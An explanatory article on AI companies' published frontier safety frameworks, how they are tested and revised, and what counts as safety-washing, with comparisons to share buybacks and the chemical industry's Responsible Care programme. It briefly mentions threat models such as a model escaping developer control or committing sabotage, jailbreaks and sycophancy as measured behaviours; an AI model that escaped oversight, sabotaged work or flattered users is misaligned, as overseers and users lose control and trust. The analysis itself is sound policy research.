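# Safety-washing and the reputational uses of AI companies' published safety frameworks

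## What published safety frameworks are and what they promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing frontier AI models for severe risks and on what it will do about the results. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Severe risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies have published frameworks since September 2023, at first without a legal duty to do so, and now also use them in sales, recruitment and public relations. Using them this way leaves the frameworks open to the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting an organisation or its work as reducing AI risk more than it does.

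### One model, from test result to release

A developer's safety framework lists the dangers it covers, which the developer chooses before testing a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The dangers listed most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The lists otherwise differ. Google DeepMind's also includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere, which sells models to businesses, names malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A developer's framework does not oblige it to act on a danger that it left off the list.

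For each listed danger, the developer usually sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices (people with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. This wording leaves much to judgement, since no test score corresponds to "meaningful". Some companies have tried to reduce the need for judgement by using numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. It found no capability thresholds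 in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

Suppose that Larch's developer has copied OpenAI's two levels. It now runs evaluations to test whether the model has reached either one. For example, Anthropic's biological evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in which it tried to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. Testers can report only the capabilities they manage to draw out of a model. If they prompt Larch carelessly, it will look safer than it is, and a determined misuser may later get more from it than they did. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, concedes that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it rated the risk of a substantial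 underestimate as low. Seven of METR's twelve companies commit to testing for a model's full capabilities.

In testing, biology students with access to Larch complete steps towards making a known pathogen, and a comparison group fails at those steps. The developer concludes that Larch has reached High.

Larch's developer must now put safeguards in place. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run Larch without the developer's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what customers can do with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find ways round the restrictions. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during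 development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model until the required safeguards exist. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. It recorded only whether each framework had such a commitment, not how firm it was. The count is also dated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026.

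In the imaginary case, Larch's developer gets its classifiers working, and its staff argue for release to whoever decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers do not include a vote on a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that company's framework, criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The executives at Larch's developer agree with their advisers, and Larch goes on sale with its classifiers switched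 on.

Finally, METR found that all twelve frameworks include a rule for changing the framework. Anthropic promises to log every change on a public page and in the policy itself. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted the threshold to track the threat it had in mind more closely. Larch's developer could likewise redraw its High threshold, for good or bad reasons, before the next model is ready.

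A real model, OpenAI's Astra, went through much the same sequence in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The post also described the stronger safeguards this finding required.

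### From a proposal to an industry habit

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 (the word "responsible" was soon disputed). OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document" on how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind came third with *The Frontier Safety Framework*, whose version history begins on 17 May 2024.

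Later that month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary international pledge. They promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR could find published frameworks from twelve of the twenty: the three pioneers plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

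As of December 2026 the latest known versions of the three main frameworks are these:

| Company | Framework | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

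The companies revise their frameworks at very different rates. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's April update introduced a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, alongside its existing Critical Capability Levels, according to a note added to an older post (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's framework is by far the oldest of the three. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Version 2 of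 OpenAI's existing framework appears to be still in force.

Promises differ in strength even within one framework. Anthropic's current framework is the clearest example because the company marks the differences itself. Its central table lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do. It declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

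What Anthropic plans to do itself can be much less demanding than what it recommends for the industry. For AI systems that could automate the work of top research teams, its own plans include ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its critical AI development work. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that no group of users, even with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are, in its words, "not hard commitments" but public targets on which it will grade itself. A reader told that Anthropic's policy "calls for" a measure therefore can't tell from that alone whether Anthropic has promised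 to take it.

### System cards and risk reports

Readers have to turn to other documents, such as system cards, to learn how a company applied its framework. A system card is a report published with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in an overview of its voluntary commitments, says that it issues one with each new model family, covering the model's capabilities, known limitations, safety evaluations and training. Larch's card would give the students' results, the finding that the model had reached High, and the evidence that the classifiers work.

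A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models with safeguards in place and explaining whether it believes the benefits justify continuing. It shares the reports with its board and the Trust, withholds some sensitive details from the public version, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

These documents can be candid. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of that doubt, it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. An outsider could not have learned any of this from the framework, so the cards and reports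 are better evidence of what a company does. But the company still writes them and chooses what they include.

### Legal duties and other readers

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but laws now cover part of their content. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" (quoted by METR) a frontier AI framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties related to frameworks. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

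Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by each publishing a second framework alongside the existing one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and treats it, rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the framework it must follow under SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic (2026), which announced the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls that policy a "voluntary framework". The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which the policy has no separate threshold. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers matters including incident response, model reporting and the allocation of responsibility. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for this document and as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

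Regulators are not the only people who use frameworks. Businesses and government departments consult them when choosing a supplier, and journalists use them to check whether a company has kept its commitments, often on behalf of people who won't read the documents themselves. Investors also have an interest in them, and Anthropic's investors now include ordinary shareholders because the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Any use of a framework to win over customers, investors, recruits or the public is a reputational use, whether or not the framework also reduces risk.

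Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down why (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He says rivals then take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. He has an obvious stake in this account, but he is also saying plainly that Anthropic wants people to notice its safety practices and choose the company because of them.

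## What safety-washing means and what it does not

A company can want people to notice its safety practices without misleading anyone about them, so critics who accuse it of safety-washing need to show more than a desire for good publicity. Critics have used the term in more than one sense since 2022.

### Where the word came from

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, adapted the idea from what environmentalists call greenwashing. He gave the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which he said spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. He took this claim from a book critical of Chevron and said he wouldn't be stunned if it were misleading. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the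 field was growing and more people stood to gain by looking helpful. He pointed to a company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project did harm, but admitted knowing only what was on its website. One reader replied that the term had been familiar in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl probably popularized it rather than coined it.

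Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) applied the idea to companies. She defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. Her list of tactics is more useful than the definition. A company might pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as an unbiased chatbot. It might set up a safety team and show it off to the media but give it little power. Or it might promote the idea that worries about AI are crazy. Few of these tactics require a false statement. Vaintrob also thought that safety-washing removes a reason to improve, since a company that already has the public's approval gains less from doing the safety work.

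*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, to mean passing off a gain in general capability as progress on safety. Larger models usually score higher on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including many presented as measures of safety, so a developer can announce a safer model when it has only built a bigger one.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and gave each model a single capabilities score. The score was the weighted combination of results that best separated the models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical, zero when they are unrelated and negative when one tends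 to reverse the other. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, correlated with capability at 81.2%, so a better score on it may show little beyond greater capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its restrictions, had a mildly negative correlation with capability. Sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, got worse as capability rose. Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability.

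These figures describe a particular set of models. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, objected that more capable models also tend to be newer and may include more safety work, which alone would produce a correlation. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations show no causal link and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models alike, but safety benchmarks with the same label do not do so consistently. The study does not attribute this to poor construction, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

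Nobody can run this test on a safety framework, because a framework has no score to correlate with anything. But readers can still compare a framework's claims with the evidence behind them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, describes Ren and colleagues' work as this kind of comparison.

### A definition for frameworks

A company safety-washes with a framework when it leads an audience to believe that the framework constrains it more than it does. Constraint here means how far the framework changes what the company does when following it puts the company at a disadvantage. The definition has four parts: a claim about the framework, an audience, the impression that audience forms, and the gap between that impression and the actual constraint.

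An exchange from September 2026 contains three of the four elements and possibly the fourth, a shortfall. A departing researcher had accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company's reply included a reference to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The reply was a claim, and its audience included people who might soon buy the company's shares. Some of them may have formed the impression that Anthropic would slow down whatever its rivals did. For those readers there was a shortfall, because Anthropic had dropped its unconditional commitment in February. Readers who thought the policy described some circumstances in which Anthropic would slow down were not misled. It is also unclear whether the description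 of the policy came from the company or the newspaper.

Safety-washing requires a claim, because a company that has claimed nothing has told nobody anything that could be wrong. The company can make the claim outside the framework's text, such as on a sales page, in the document's title, or by putting a powerless safety team in front of journalists. But the claim has to come from the company or have its encouragement. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the developer of Larch, an imaginary model, has promised to halt at any sign of danger. The mistake is the newspaper's, but the developer adopts the claim if it starts sending the article to customers.

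A critic also has to name the audience, because the same words mislead some people and not others. A lawyer will notice that Larch's developer says it "may" pause, while a hospital manager comparing suppliers may notice only the heading, "When we pause". Professional buyers are protected from deception too, at least in American law. Mondaq's *Operation AI Comply 2 Years Later* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, holds marketing aimed at businesses to the same standards on deception as marketing aimed at consumers. The audience can also be inside the company. Vaintrob worried about people who go to work for harmful companies because they don't know about the harm.

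Strictly speaking, a claim is safety-washing only if it leaves somebody with a false impression, and a claim that nobody believes is only an attempt. But critics rarely have a survey of what customers believe, and they could seldom make the charge if they needed one. A more practical test is what the relevant kind of reader would reasonably take the claim to mean.

Critics most often misunderstand the shortfall, which is the difference between how much constraint people believe exists and how much does. It does not depend on how much constraint the critic would like. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, conflated the two in remarks reproduced in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She objected that Anthropic's policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present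 harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. That may be a good criticism of what the policy covers, but it shows safety-washing only if Anthropic led people to think the policy covered those errors. She also said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" with which it had marketed itself. That does accuse Anthropic of safety-washing, but supporting it requires separate evidence of what people believed and what the policy actually required.

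### Intent, and misleading with true sentences

None of the four parts refers to the company's intent. Intent could arguably be added as a fifth, because most people hear "safety-washing" as an accusation of bad faith, and researchers who sincerely care about AI risk resent it. If the term covers honest mistakes, it will make the people who made them look dishonest.

The case against requiring intent is stronger. Outsiders can compare a sales page with a framework, but they can't know what the writers intended, so requiring it would make most charges impossible to prove. The staff who write a framework may believe all of it, while the staff who write the brochure have read only the summary, and customers can be misled although nobody planned it. Ren and colleagues allow for this when they write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" "intentionally or not". One innocent cause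 they suggest is that people tend to treat research as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Even Scholl, who thought that the central examples of greenwashing involve deception, was sure that some of the people who put up hotel signs about reusing towels earnestly care. Intent greatly affects how much blame a company deserves, so a critic who has evidence of it should present it as a further charge.

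A company can also mislead people without writing anything false. The butterflies in Chevron's advertisements, for example, are real. Ren and colleagues give an example from AI, involving a bias test called BBQ. Some of its questions provide enough context to determine the right answer, and the test includes them only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety measure, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake. Even if the scores were accurate, labeling them a safety measure would mislead readers.

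A true figure can be misleading when it is used for the wrong comparison. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but more accurate models also tend to score better on it. Ren and colleagues accept that it may be a fair way to compare several techniques on one model. Across different language models, however, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%. A developer who cites it to show that a new model is better at judging its own uncertainty has therefore mostly shown that the model gets more answers right.

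Frameworks lend themselves to the same thing. Larch's developer can state on page two that it will not release a High model without safeguards, and on page nineteen that the chief executive may waive any requirement. Both sentences are true. If the developer quotes only page two to customers, it misleads them by omission. Mondaq's *AI-washing Legal Risk* makes the corresponding point about AI products: a seller who presents a tool as dependable where errors have serious consequences, and does not disclose that it makes them, misrepresents it. (AI-washing is exaggerating a product's use of AI, which a company can do without mentioning safety at all.)

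### Greenwashing, sales talk and honest failure

Greenwashing works the same way as safety-washing, but its critics usually have more to measure. A commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out that outsiders can examine a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Vaintrob replied that people know less about the right approach to food or climate than this implies. This exchange took place eight months before the first safety framework appeared. Frameworks make the problem more manageable because outsiders can often find out whether a company that promised a three-month pause took one, even though nobody can say whether the pause would prevent a catastrophe.

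Ethics washing is a broader charge than safety-washing. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, it occurs where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". This definition fits statements of corporate values, which seldom require anything specific, better than it fits safety frameworks. A framework can be both an asset and a constraint, since a company may win customers with a rule and then obey it. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) warns that corporate ethics work, even where it has some value, may stop the public from thinking of alternatives. An honest framework could have this effect, which might be a good reason to object to it, but this wouldn't be safety-washing because nobody has to believe anything false about the framework for it to happen.

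The law in many countries tolerates some sales talk, such as "the best coffee in town", on the ground that no sensible buyer relies on it. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by City AM used a similar phrase, "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", although anyone who could inspect rivals' safeguards could partly check that claim. Even a phrase too vague to sue over can give an investor a false idea of what a framework requires.

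Courts may soon rule on specific safety claims. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, a consultant's commentary on news reports, writes that eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. According to Neely, they argue that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and their case does not depend on the model being dangerous. No court has yet tested the allegations, and Neely does not mention OpenAI's safety framework.

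Honest failure is also not safety-washing. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because its testers missed something. Whether it misled anyone depends on what it had said about the tests. Disclosing their weaknesses keeps a failure honest, as when Anthropic admitted, though after the fact, that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques. Publishing aspirations is harmless too, as long as the developer presents them as aspirations. If a salesperson told a customer that one of the non-binding goals in Anthropic's roadmap was a commitment, that would be safety-washing, even though the roadmap itself is honest.

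### Motive and effect

Much of the confusion about the word "safety-washing" comes from treating a company's motive as evidence of its framework's effect. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer two terms that help separate them. Something can count as washing if its rhetoric exaggerates or conceals an effect, while a pretext hides a motive. A company can be guilty of either without the other, as the table shows.

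| | The framework constrains the company as much as its audience believes | The framework constrains the company less than its audience believes |
|---|---|---|
| **The company wrote it mainly to reduce risk** | Sound policy | Safety-washing, probably without intent |
| **The company wrote it mainly to improve its image** | Reputational use without safety-washing | Safety-washing as critics usually picture it |

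Companies have mixed motives, so few fit entirely in one row. The column matters more, and four cases show how to use the definition to choose the right one.

Suppose first that Larch's developer sincerely promises to hold back any High model until its safeguards work. If the developer keeps its promise but the tests miss a capability and somebody is harmed, this is honest failure. If instead a rival's launch frightens the board into releasing Larch without its classifiers, the framework was less binding than customers believed, and probably always had been, though even the board didn't know it. The developer safety-washed without intending to. It would be harsh to blame the board for the original promise, but if the promise is still on the website a month after the release, the board can no longer claim it didn't know.

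Now suppose that the chief executive cares nothing about biological risk and wants a contract with a hospital. He orders a strict framework because the hospital asks for one, and the company delays Larch by six weeks to comply with it. This is not safety-washing, since the hospital gets the constraint it believes it is getting. His cynicism is still a reason to watch him, because the constraint may last only as long as the hospital keeps asking for it. There may also be other grounds for complaint. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use evaluations and other safety practices to steer regulators towards voluntary standards, without claiming that the practices fail to protect anyone. A framework can therefore do what its author says it does and also help to keep stricter laws away.

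The third framework is vague, but the company says on the first page that it contains principles, that the company will use its judgement, and that it may depart from them. Nobody who reads that page will overestimate the constraint, so there is no shortfall. The framework may still be a poor one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, suggests that flexibility may be appropriate if a framework mainly guides a company's internal experiments, but that the implications differ if outsiders are to use it to hold the company to account. Even if the framework is candid, the company's brochure misleads people if it leaves out the caveats and says only "we follow a rigorous safety framework".

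The strict framework that its author expects to rewrite is the hardest of the four cases to judge. A rule can be sincere even if its author expects to revise it, since legislatures often amend laws and tests for AI models go out of date quickly. If Larch's developer says that it will probably adjust its thresholds as the science improves, and does so, its audience has little reason to complain. But if the developer privately expects to loosen the pause commitment before any model triggers it, publishing the framework is safety-washing, even if the developer would rather keep the rule. Every sentence in the framework is true on the day of publication, but customers believe in a constraint that will probably be gone when they need it. The developer's expectations are evidence of how much the framework really constrains it, but outsiders will seldom have that evidence at the time.

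### Whether anyone can refute the charge

A determined critic can describe any safety work as publicity. If a company publishes a strict framework, the critic can say that it is better advertising than a lax one. If the company delays a product to comply, the critic can say that the delay earns it good press. Nothing the company does could count in its favour under this reasoning, so customers cannot learn anything about the company from the accusation.

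Some uses of the word invite this objection. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, accuses Anthropic of "safety washing frontier AI development" as a whole. She does name a claim, that the company can build superintelligence safely, and replies that nobody knows whether this is possible. But more fundamentally, she thinks it is wrong for anyone to try without a scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent. Nothing Anthropic could write into its framework would satisfy her, because she objects to the company's business rather than to a misleading account of its rules.

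The commenter on Vaintrob's post feared that the term would be used to attack anyone who disagreed with the speaker about the best approach. For example, researchers who find the arguments about human extinction flimsy and work on nearer dangers, such as faulty medical diagnosis, could sincerely call their work AI safety and still face the accusation. Vaintrob answered that she did not want the term used that way either, but that a company does cause confusion when it works on sexist outputs because the harder problems look too hard, and calls the result "safety". Under the definition for frameworks, neither kind of researcher is safety-washing if they say plainly which dangers they are working on.

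The answer to the objection is that a critic must name a claim and a shortfall that other people can check. Suppose a critic says that Larch's developer tells customers it delays unsafe releases but has never delayed one. The developer can produce dated records showing that it held Larch back for six weeks, and the critic should then withdraw the accusation. A critic who replies that the delay was itself good publicity is now arguing about the developer's motive rather than the policy's effect.

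The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where many of Ren's co-authors worked, made both kinds of charge in a statement of 18 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the headline accusation that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", which nobody could confirm or refute without first agreeing on what a safe AI company is. The group also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while stepping back from earlier commitments, and the signatories question the removal of its promise to pause independently. This second charge concerns a particular audience and a documented change to a particular document. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it announced the rewrite itself, which is hard to reconcile with Mint's paraphrase that it retreated "quietly". It is still unclear whether investors and recruits went on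 believing in the old promise after February, and whether Anthropic encouraged them to.

Some accusations of safety-washing will remain unresolved for lack of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that published documents cannot show whether companies keep their commitments in practice, and that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. A critic who suspects that a company is falling short internally may be unable to prove it, and should say so. The company usually has the records that would settle the question, and can publish them if they support its case.

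## Policies adopted for show in other industries

In older industries, researchers have been able to compare hundreds of corporate promises with what the companies did next. Much of this work starts from the sociological idea of decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy without changing everyday practice.

### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations had so many formal rules when researchers kept finding that staff ignored them. They argued that organisations adopt rules not only to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation, but also because outsiders expect them to. Once the public and the courts think that any proper company has a safety department, a company without one looks negligent, whether or not the department would prevent accidents.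 Meyer and Rowan called these shared expectations "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they work.

Rules can interfere with an organisation's work, because a general rule may suit a particular case badly and different groups of outsiders may demand incompatible things. An organisation that checked itself closely against all its rules would mostly produce a public record of its own failings. If it openly rejected the rules, it would lose the approval they bring. So it keeps the rules but lets daily work depart from them. Managers leave decisions to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

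Organisations can adopt policies for show without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan thought the resulting confidence in an organisation was "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in it often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. They expected policy to be decoupled from practice mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its graduates nothing. In this respect, the safety of an AI model is closer to the quality of a school's teaching.

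Meyer and Rowan based the theory on qualitative work on schools. The theory explained how decoupling happens but did not predict which organisations would do it.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tested whether companies adopt policies for show by studying share buybacks, in which a company uses its cash to buy its own shares from investors. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors' typical reaction to a buyback announcement changed from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as ideas about good corporate practice changed. A buyback plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when, so a company can gain investors' approval by announcing a plan without spending the cash.

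Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after a plan's adoption, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares the company bought by the number it could still have bought under the plan. The average was 9%.

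They expected chief executives to prefer keeping control of the cash, and strong boards to insist on the buyback. They measured a chief executive's power by combining how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. So did companies that shared a director with a company that had neglected its own plan, which suggests that executives learned from one another that they could get away with it.

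These effects were modest. Yearly purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower with a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power. They were about two points lower when a company was linked to others that had bought none, rather than all, of the shares they had announced they would buy.

Investors did little to prevent this. In earlier work, Westphal and Zajac had studied executive pay plans that companies presented as tying pay to long-term performance, and found that 54% of them never granted anyone a share. Investors rewarded the announcements anyway. In some of their buyback models, companies with more shares held by pension funds, banks and other large investors carried out less of their plans, even though such investors might be expected to watch companies more closely.

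A company can announce a buyback sincerely and still not finish it, because a lawsuit or a price war can change its plans. The finance professor David Ikenberry argues in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) that phantom programmes exist but are rare. Baker, Veit and Powell add in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a larger buyback than it expects to make, though companies have a reason to do so because the share price usually rises. We therefore can't infer from the 9% average how many promises were insincere. Westphal and Zajac's stronger evidence is that unfinished buybacks were concentrated among companies with weak boards, a pattern that random misfortunes should not produce.

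### A safety programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles AI safety frameworks more closely. The industry's trade association created it in October 1989, after public opinion of chemical companies had been falling for years and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

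Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, one required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year in a report that the chief executive signed. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had never done so.

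King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cut pollution faster than non-members. Since 1987, US law had required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release, and classed each facility as dirty or clean for its type depending on whether it released more or less than that.

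Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. They may have wanted the programme's advice, but they also had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies had joined or left, so this comparison had little power to detect an effect. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than other companies, but it is uncertain whether it slowed them down.

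The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by roughly 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. A member could therefore have truthfully told customers that it belonged to a safety programme and that the industry's pollution had fallen sharply. Customers would naturally have assumed that the programme was responsible.

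The study would make members look dirtier than they were if they reported their releases more carefully than non-members did. Toxic releases are also only part of what the codes covered, and members may have done better in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies. The industry later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's response that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

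### Which promises companies kept

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate one another. A detailed study had judged the institute highly successful, but it had the support of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice the institute gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and the commission inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to administer penalties itself, partly because competition law limits how far companies may punish one another.

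Research on pollution permits and inspections complicates this conclusion. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an early paper by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short on a US Environmental Protection Agency programme in which facilities promise to look for their own violations and report them. On average, facilities that made the promise later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities with clean records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement among those with a history of violations.

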